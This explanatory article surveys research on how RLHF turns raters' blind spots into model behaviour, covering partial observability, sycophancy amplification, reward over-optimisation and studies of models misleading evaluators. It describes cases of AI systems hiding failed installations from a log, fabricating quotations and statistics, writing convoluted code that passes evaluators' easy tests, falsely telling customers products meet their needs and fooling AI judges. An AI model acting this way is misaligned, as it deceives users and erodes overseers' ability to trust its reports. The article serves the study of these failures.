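Sometimes the relevant facts exist when the rater judges, but the rater can't see them. Researchers call this partial observability. In a case from 2020 that Casper and colleagues describe, raters watched flat images of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference from that angle. Language models now run commands and read web pages out of the rater's view, and the rater may see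 only a short log or the final answer.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards when the rater sees only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater forms a belief about the part of s they can't see and judges by G_obs(s), the value they expect given that belief. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it recovers G_obs instead of G. Training therefore pushes up J_obs(π), the average apparent value of what a policy π does, which can differ from its average true value, J(π).

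The gap between the two values can run either way:

E⁺(s) = max( 0, G_obs(s) − G(s) )

E⁻(s) = max( 0, G(s) − G_obs(s) )

E⁺ is the amount by which the rater overestimates the result, and E⁻ the amount by which they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these under each policy to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference (higher J_obs), and the rater overestimates it more (higher average E⁺).
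- **Overjustification:** the policy is truly worse than the reference (lower J), and the rater underestimates it less (lower average E⁻). It has given up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that if the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the first must show at least one of these failures relative to the second. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The result follows because apparent value minus true value equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it, which requires a higher average E⁺ or a lower average E⁻.

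Their main example is a software assistant that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation 11, and a failed one −4. The rater sees a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. A successful installation then still appears in the log, but a failed one does not. The rater dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones and values them at −5.

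If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it, or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. How the rater values that log depends on how likely they think a hidden failure is. In case 1 of the table, the installation has a 50% chance of working, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a log that doesn't mention CUDA means a hidden failure. In case 2, these probabilities are 10% and 90%.

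| What the assistant does | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the honest attempt is best, but hiding errors looks better to the rater, so RLHF selects the policy that hides them, a failure called deceptive inflation. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the rater's suspicion exceeds five in six.

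Suspicion causes a different problem in case 2, where the installation will almost certainly fail and the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A silent log now looks terrible to the rater, so RLHF selects a visible attempt at the installation, which proves that the assistant hid nothing. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

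The result is a theorem supported by small simulations with artificial raters, and it doesn't measure how often language models behave this way. It relies on some generous assumptions, such as that raters choose consistently with their beliefs, apart from some randomness. However, the gap would close if raters knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, which the paper calls unrealistic.

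### Does "error" presuppose a true preference?

A sceptic can object that raters have no true preference apart from their ratings. RLHF has roots in the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. On a strict reading of that theory, a rater who picks the flattering answer wanted flattery.

The objection is right that ratings alone can't show which of them are errors. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that one can't infer both a person's values and how they choose from their choices without further assumptions. The rater who chose the 90% answer to the medical question may have wanted the truth and misjudged it, or may have wanted a short answer and judged correctly, and the rating would be the same either way. Calling it an error requires evidence from outside the rating, and how much of that evidence exists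 depends on the kind of case.

Some ratings are factually wrong. The rater meant to pick the correct answer but picked an incorrect one, and arithmetic or experiment can show the error. The physicists who wrote TheoPhysEval's solutions corrected them once they saw the flaws, so the wrong numbers did not reflect what they wanted.

Raters would withdraw other ratings on reflection. Suppose a user plans to stop speaking to a sister after one quarrel, and a rater picks the response that encourages them. After thinking about the sister's side for ten minutes, the rater might choose the other response. The standard here is the rater's later judgement, which is reasonable but less firm, because people reflect in different ways and can argue themselves out of a good first impression.

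The remaining cases are honest disagreements in which neither side is mistaken. For example, one rater may like blunt criticism of a poem while another prefers gentle criticism. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which posts they label toxic, and that on subjective tasks a model that keeps individual perspectives can outperform one trained on the majority vote. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label contested and value-based claims separately from invalid ones. Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer agreement on contested moral questions, and this may be what they want. Their even stronger preference for agreement on invalid moral claims is harder to defend, though someone had to decide which moral claims count as invalid.

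Honest disagreement among raters can still lead to misspecification, because a standard reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score. If 60% of raters prefer blunt criticism, the blunt response scores about 0.4 points higher for every user, including those who agree with the other 40%. Developers wouldn't learn which group a particular user belongs to by collecting more ratings.

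## How does training enlarge errors in the ratings?

Ratings discourage only the mistakes that raters notice, so training makes those mistakes rarer. But a response with an unnoticed mistake can still win its comparison, and training then makes everything in that response more likely, including the mistake.

Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and raters would notice 150 of them. Training cuts the noticeable mistakes to 15. The mistakes raters would miss rise from 50 to 60, because some of them, such as wrong figures stated confidently, make an answer look better. The total falls from 200 to 75, but raters would now miss 80% of the mistakes instead of 25%.

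A mistake that raters miss spreads only if it is more common in high-scoring responses than in the rest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a similar effect in image classifiers that exaggerated the links between gender and activity in their training pictures.

### How scores change behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases an unwanted behaviour and by how much. Their main case is a model that endorses a false belief the user has expressed. They take the reward model's scores as given and assume that training reaches the best possible policy for this objective:

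E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In this section, β measures optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes responses towards higher scores. Many papers, including Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, instead use β for the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The pressure is the reciprocal of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.25 corresponds to a pressure of 4.

The best policy has a simple form:

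π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight, e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. Dividing by Z, the average weight over the starting model's responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 4. If the starting model would never give a response, that response's probability stays at zero.

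To follow a behaviour through this reweighting, let g equal 1 for responses that show it and 0 for the rest. The average of g is then the behaviour's share of responses, and it changes by

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀( g, e^(βr) ) / Z

The subscript 0 means that the average or covariance is over the starting model's responses. The proof starts from the new average of g, which is E₀[g · e^(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the old average leaves the covariance divided by Z, because Z is the average of e^(βr). A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a behaviour spreads exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger weights. The theorem also applies to good behaviour, so accuracy spreads if accurate responses score higher.

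If p is the behaviour's starting share, the formula becomes

p_β − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of responses that show the behaviour and m₀ the average weight of those that don't.

When optimization pressure β is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in p is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between the two groups. For sycophancy, this difference is the reward tilt, or how much higher the reward model scores agreeing with a user's false belief than correcting it. A little training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt if the tilt is positive and reduces it if negative.

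### A worked example

Suppose that every response agreeing with a user's false belief scores 0.5 points more than every response correcting it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then have a fairly mild preference for agreement, choosing it in σ(0.5), or about 62%, of comparisons between the two kinds of response.

Because the gap is constant, training multiplies the odds of agreement by a single factor:

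new odds = old odds × e^(0.5β)

If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At β = 4 the factor is e², about 7.39, so the odds become 3.17 and the model agrees 3.17/4.17, or 76%, of the time. If it starts by agreeing 0.1% of the time, the odds are about 0.001. The same factor raises them to 0.0074, so the model agrees about 0.7% of the time.

| Pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 0.1% |
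|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 148 | 98.5% | 13% |

The raters in this example chose correction in 38% of mixed comparisons, but at β = 10 the model that initially corrected the user 30% of the time does so less than 2% of the time. If it had started from an even split, β = 1 would have reproduced the raters' proportions of 62% and 38%. A higher β exaggerates the difference because the objective rewards the model for scoring well, not for matching how often raters choose each kind of answer.

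The KL penalty also does little to restrain a flaw that the starting model already has. In the example, raising agreement from 30% to 100%, with nothing else changed, gives a KL divergence of only log(1/0.3), or 1.2, compared with 6.9 if agreement had started at 0.1%.

Real score gaps vary, and real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular model will behave.

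### Tracing the tilt to raters' comparisons

In this account, pressure enlarges a tilt but doesn't create one. Shapira and colleagues look for its source in mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Only these comparisons bear directly on how the two groups score relative to each other. The paper's statistic is the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement:

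B(x) = E[ log( P / (1 − P) ) ]

P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in a mixed pair, and the average is over all such pairs. B equals the reward tilt exactly if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. In the worked example, log(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5, which matches the tilt of 0.5 points.

The average of the log-odds, B, can differ in sign from the majority vote. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 65% of the time, while the tenth is offensive and wins only once in 1,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in about 58% of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.13 because the offensive response's near-certain loss outweighs the narrow wins of the other nine. Very weak pressure would therefore reduce agreement slightly. Stronger pressure almost eliminates the offensive responses and makes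 the remaining agreeing ones more common, so at β = 1 agreement rises from 30% to about 42%, nearly the same as with a constant gap.

Actual preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for that case:

tilt ≥ B − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons, and all the probabilities involved lie between δ and 1 − δ. The guarantee is loose. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the subtracted term is about 0.56, enough to cancel a B of 0.5. The paper also gives an example with four responses in which B is about +0.32 but the fitted tilt is about −0.07. So a slight lean among raters doesn't guarantee a tilt in the same direction, but a strong lean combined with a well-fitted reward model does.

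The theorems assume that raters are biased toward responses that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement makes a response more likely to be preferred, which is one reason to expect this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers.

### When the effect is weak, absent or reversed

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost always corrects the user. It is about 0.001 at a starting rate of agreement of 0.1%, compared with 0.21 at 30%. Moderate pressure therefore changes such a model little, though enough pressure raised its rate of agreement to 13% in the example. The factor is also small when the starting model nearly always agrees, because there is little agreement left to add.

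A model can still abandon an answer it is confident in when the user suggests another. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different stages of training. They measured a model's confidence in its answer as the answer's log-probability minus that of a chosen wrong option. When the prompt opened with a user's suggestion of the wrong option, models with post-training (everything after pretraining) switched to it on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, they switched on 61–100%. Every OLMo 2 checkpoint tested in conversation abandoned all the answers it had been most confident in. So p has to be measured with prompts that contain the user's belief, because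 neutral questions can badly underestimate it.

If the reward instead favours correction by 0.5 points, the same calculation gives a fall in agreement from 30% to 21% at β = 1 and to about 5% at β = 4. Stronger optimisation reduces sycophancy in this case, so it would be wrong to say that optimisation makes models sycophantic in general.

Rare but extreme scores can reverse which behaviour training favours as pressure grows. Shapira and colleagues prove this using a case in which agreement always scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose one correction in 100 scores 3. The average correction then scores only 0.03, so weak pressure favours agreement. Because the weights grow exponentially with the scores, the exceptional corrections dominate as pressure increases. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 49% at β = 1, drops back to 39% at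 β = 2 and falls to 9% at β = 3. If the two groups are swapped, a reward that favours correction on average ends up promoting a few high-scoring flattering answers. Predicting the effect of heavy optimisation therefore requires knowing how the highest scores are distributed, as well as the average.

### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the tilt is positive in practice, using factual questions to which Sharma and colleagues had added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

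On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing with the user's mistake had a higher average score than correcting it. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer that the model had already given. Training a model on these scores would reward it for confirming the user's mistake on those prompts.

The team next used best-of-N selection to test whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. In this method, a model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The model's parameters stay fixed, and a larger N means more optimisation pressure. If every agreeing response outscored every correcting one, a model that agrees 30% of the time would return a correction only when all N responses were corrections. With N = 4, agreement would rise to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

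Scores usually overlap, and a further theorem covers the general case:

p_N − p = N · Cov₀( g, U^(N−1) )

U is the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. For a response at the 90th percentile, U^(N−1) is 0.73 when N = 4 but 0.001 when N = 64, so a large N selects almost entirely from the highest-scoring responses. This formula describes the selection exactly, whereas the formula for training assumes an ideal optimiser.

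Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N to a different model from the one that had written the 128 responses. As predicted, increasing N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on the rest.

This is good evidence that a tilt in the scores carries over into behaviour. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and to select the answers, and nobody collected new human ratings. The instructions may also have made the agreeing responses warmer or more assured, and the experiment didn't control for length or tone, so some of the tilt could be a preference for that style. Companies often use much larger reward models, which might be better at detecting false claims, although size made no visible difference between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

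The team also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. Sycophancy can rise overall even if the ratings favour correction on most prompts, because the size of the change on each prompt depends on how strongly the ratings favour one response and how often the model agreed with the user before training.

### What happens in complete training runs

If amplification explained most sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this with three tests on each of three open models, for nine comparisons in total. The models' developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image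 when giving advice.

After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. Yang and colleagues think the supervised fine-tuning examples are more likely to be the main source of the sycophancy, partly because there were 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference examples.

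Yao and colleagues found that the effect of training depends on the behaviour measured. After pretraining alone, models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. At that point they rarely backed down when a user simply objected, but they began to do so in post-training. This tendency didn't always grow with preference training. In the OLMo 2 models it increased at every stage, while in Tülu 3 it peaked after supervised fine-tuning and then declined.

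The preference stage can still have a large effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions they could answer, then told them they were wrong. OLMo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the preference stage. That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

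The increase came largely from which models had written the responses. In about half the data, a large model had written every preferred response and a small one every rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to back down when challenged. OLMo apparently picked up this habit from subtle differences between the two models' writing. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on this part of the data, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also used an AI judge to check whether the preferred responses agreed with users more often, and found that they didn't. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

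The covariance theorem can still apply here, because DPO also scores responses implicitly, and those scores may favour backing down. But any such bias cannot be traced to comparisons in which someone preferred agreement. A rise in sycophancy after preference training is therefore not enough to show that raters' errors caused it.

These studies don't rule out raters' errors as a cause in other models either. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 relied heavily on AI judges or on rules about which model wrote a response, so their preference stages don't directly test the effect of human ratings. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger commercial models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Some of the sycophancy that appears before the preference stage could therefore have come from human ratings collected for another model. The amplification mechanism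 is well established mathematically and in selection experiments, but how much of the sycophancy it causes in any given assistant is uncertain.

### When the score stops tracking the raters

Everything described so far could happen even if the reward model predicted raters' judgements perfectly. Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which the reward model's score keeps rising although raters would no longer prefer the responses. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

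Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. When they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

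For best-of-N selection, a simple curve described the gold score:

R = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data, and the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). For best-of-N, the standard formula for the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from experiments with N up to 1,000 and confirmed that it held for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b·log d in place of b·d. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

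Training enlarges errors partly by favouring responses that the proxy overrates by chance. If a proxy's score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring response is likely to have both high quality and an error in its favour. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is error. This effect alone would only slow the improvement, so the eventual fall in the gold score must have another cause, such as the proxy making larger mistakes on unusual responses.

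Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The problem resembles picking the best of many random draws with only a limited number of comparisons to go on. The best of n draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as n grows, roughly as √(log n), and comparisons can identify good responses only among those they cover.

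A test of the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, the measure was the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. The predicted curve explained about 95–99% of the variation, and it also held when random errors changed a third of the labels. The curve implies that more data helps only slowly. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, increases √(log M) by only about 40%. The optimization pressure that the data can safely support grows in proportion to log M, so it roughly doubles.

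Other methods have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for DPO and related algorithms, using GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with two alternatives, using best-of-N selection with N up to 405. The standard model's own scores rose the most, but the gold model gave the lowest scores to the responses it selected.

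In every experiment that uses a gold model, that model is right by definition. The proxies fail because they have learned its preferences imperfectly, and more data or a larger proxy reduces the problem, though slowly. Shapira and colleagues instead assume a reward model that has learned raters' preferences perfectly from unlimited data. Even then, a bias that comes from the raters remains.

Developers can detect over-optimisation by showing the trained model's responses to new raters and checking whether the raters like them less than the reward model predicted. This check can miss an amplified rating error, because new raters who share the error will also approve of the responses.

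## Does training on ratings make models more convincing without making them more correct?

To detect an error that old and new raters share, researchers need questions with known answers and people who judge the model's responses without seeing the correct answers. The researchers can then compare how often people accept the model's wrong answers before and after training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison using 150 hours of human evaluation. After RLHF, their models were hardly any better at a reading task and a programming task, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. The team stressed that it had followed standard practice and had not steered the models towards deception, a claim that later became the main point of dispute.

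### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

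The team trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each task, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. They trained the task-specific one to predict how people with no time limit judged arguments about reading questions, and the general one on about 39,000 comparisons made by Chatbot Arena users.

The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to stand in for a human evaluator. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 to the rest. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

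Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the arguments, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task.

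| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false positives (wrong answers accepted as right) as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points; the relative rises are 59% and 62%. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that, with the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than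 chance after RLHF.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors judging the model's output after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The evaluators weren't trying less hard either, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

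Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Before RLHF, wrong arguments were often easy to recognize. Some cited irrelevant evidence, and others started by supporting one option but drifted into supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments consistently supported one option, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

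The model made up evidence before and after RLHF, but what it made up afterward was more believable. For a question about open-access journals, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with economic benefits in the millions and billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed with the wrong answer because of these statistics. The model also quoted real text selectively. For a question about a story, it defended the wrong answer, that beings called Belphins were aliens and not robots, by quoting lines that an evaluator took as proof.

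RLHF changed the programs in ways that made their errors harder to catch with the evaluators' usual checks. On one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests and the one written after it passed only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the mistake in the earlier program because it was in a clearly separated function. The later program had nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so evaluators resorted to writing tests, and it passed all of them. Wrong programs written after RLHF also contained fewer obvious hazards, such as reading past the end of a list, which evaluators tended to look for first.

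None of this requires an intention to deceive, because a reward for passing two easy tests favours programs that pass easy tests. But the results may be hard to detect by looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that works from a model's internal activations. It detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

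### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), after setting out to build on it. Using the original code, they reproduced the training result for the reading task with the general reward. The reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's model, from before reinforcement learning, answered B in 88.5% of cases.

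The code cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. According to GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would reach only about 57% accuracy.

The reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the options and the argument itself, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't explain this. In the programming task, the code cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read.

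To repair the setup, the team gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can't take such long inputs. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The score rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

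The re-examination re-ran only one of the three settings, partly because each run used eight high-end processors for about three days. It also didn't include a human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and its arguments for those wrong answers could have become more persuasive.

In a further run, the team kept the new base model and instructions but again cut the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the earlier combination of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. The missing information therefore explains why the model couldn't become much more accurate, but it can't be the whole explanation for the reward hacking. The base model or the instructions must have mattered too, and no run separates them. This is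 hard to reconcile with the re-examination's own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. A model could also become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, which would not show up as reward hacking in this run.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the article imitates people who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. Judges in earlier research on supervising AI hadn't seen the full passage either, and popular training software often truncates long inputs. The team still considered the deception unintended because they had not prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had help that these reward models lacked, such as a tool that marked which quotations were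 genuine.

The reply is convincing about raters, who often judge long documents they have barely read, but less so about the model in training, because few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a story it hasn't received. The experiment also supports a narrower claim than many readers took from it. *The Policy Cliff*, for instance, cites it as evidence about standard RLHF.

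Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They think the experiment probably exaggerates how strongly models respond to that incentive when developers train them on annotator feedback. The human measurements remain valid, but it is uncertain how often ordinary training produces models like these.

### When persuasion pays better than accuracy

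A little arithmetic shows why the missing stories matter so much. Suppose a model's answers are correct a share p of the time. The judge, which may be a rater or a reward model, accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is the false positive rate. The total share accepted is

approval = p·a + (1 − p)·f

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. If a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, they accept both at the same rate, so training can raise approval only by making answers more convincing, and getting more of them right has no effect.

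If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, raising a model's accuracy from 50% to 60% raises its approval rate by 6 percentage points. If its wrong answers instead become convincing enough that the judge accepts 40% of them, approval rises by 5 points when half the answers are wrong, but by only 1 point when a tenth are. Persuasive falsehoods therefore add least to approval, compared with gains in accuracy, when the model is usually right and the judge is competent.

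The model also needs some way of finding the right answer. In the original reading experiment, neither the model nor the judge could usually find it, but both could after the repairs. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions from memory or say that they didn't know. Even graders who knew the answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions, because a reward can only select among answers that the model already gives.

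In a third case, the model has information that the rater lacks. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that had a table of each product's features, while customers had to ask about them. Another language model played the customers during training and rated the service before learning whether the purchase met its needs. The ratings rose throughout training, but the average value of the purchases fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required, although neither did.

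The team then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained in this way. This half rated the service 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirements, and their regret rate was 64%. People who used a chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome were about as satisfied at first (3.69) and remained satisfied (3.71), with a regret rate of 23%. No group used an untrained chatbot, so the evidence that training made the advice worse comes from the simulated customers.

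Training can also make a model more convincing without making it more correct when the judge has all the information it needs. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, which contain everything needed to solve them. An AI judge read each problem and solution and decided, without an answer key, whether the final answer was correct. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a judge of 7 billion, its acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58% and its accuracy stayed at 33%. One accepted solution was right at every step until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

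When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about 5 points of accuracy, while the smaller one made no detectable gain. The AI judges therefore held back the larger model's accuracy. Even a judge with all the relevant information needs the skill to use it. These runs had no KL penalty and no human judges, so the effects may differ in size for a typical assistant.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

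Most later studies with human participants address a question close to Wen and colleagues', but not the same one. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The team trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to select the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

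Two versions of GPT-4o differed more. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had changed the post-training between them, but outsiders don't know how, so the comparison can't show that human ratings caused these differences.

The false claims were probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. The persuasive models made more factual claims of every kind, and a model told to fabricate information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Training for persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful conversations, accuracy rose by nearly 5 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

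*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF, but it measures misleading language rather than whether people accept wrong answers. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In conversations about products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

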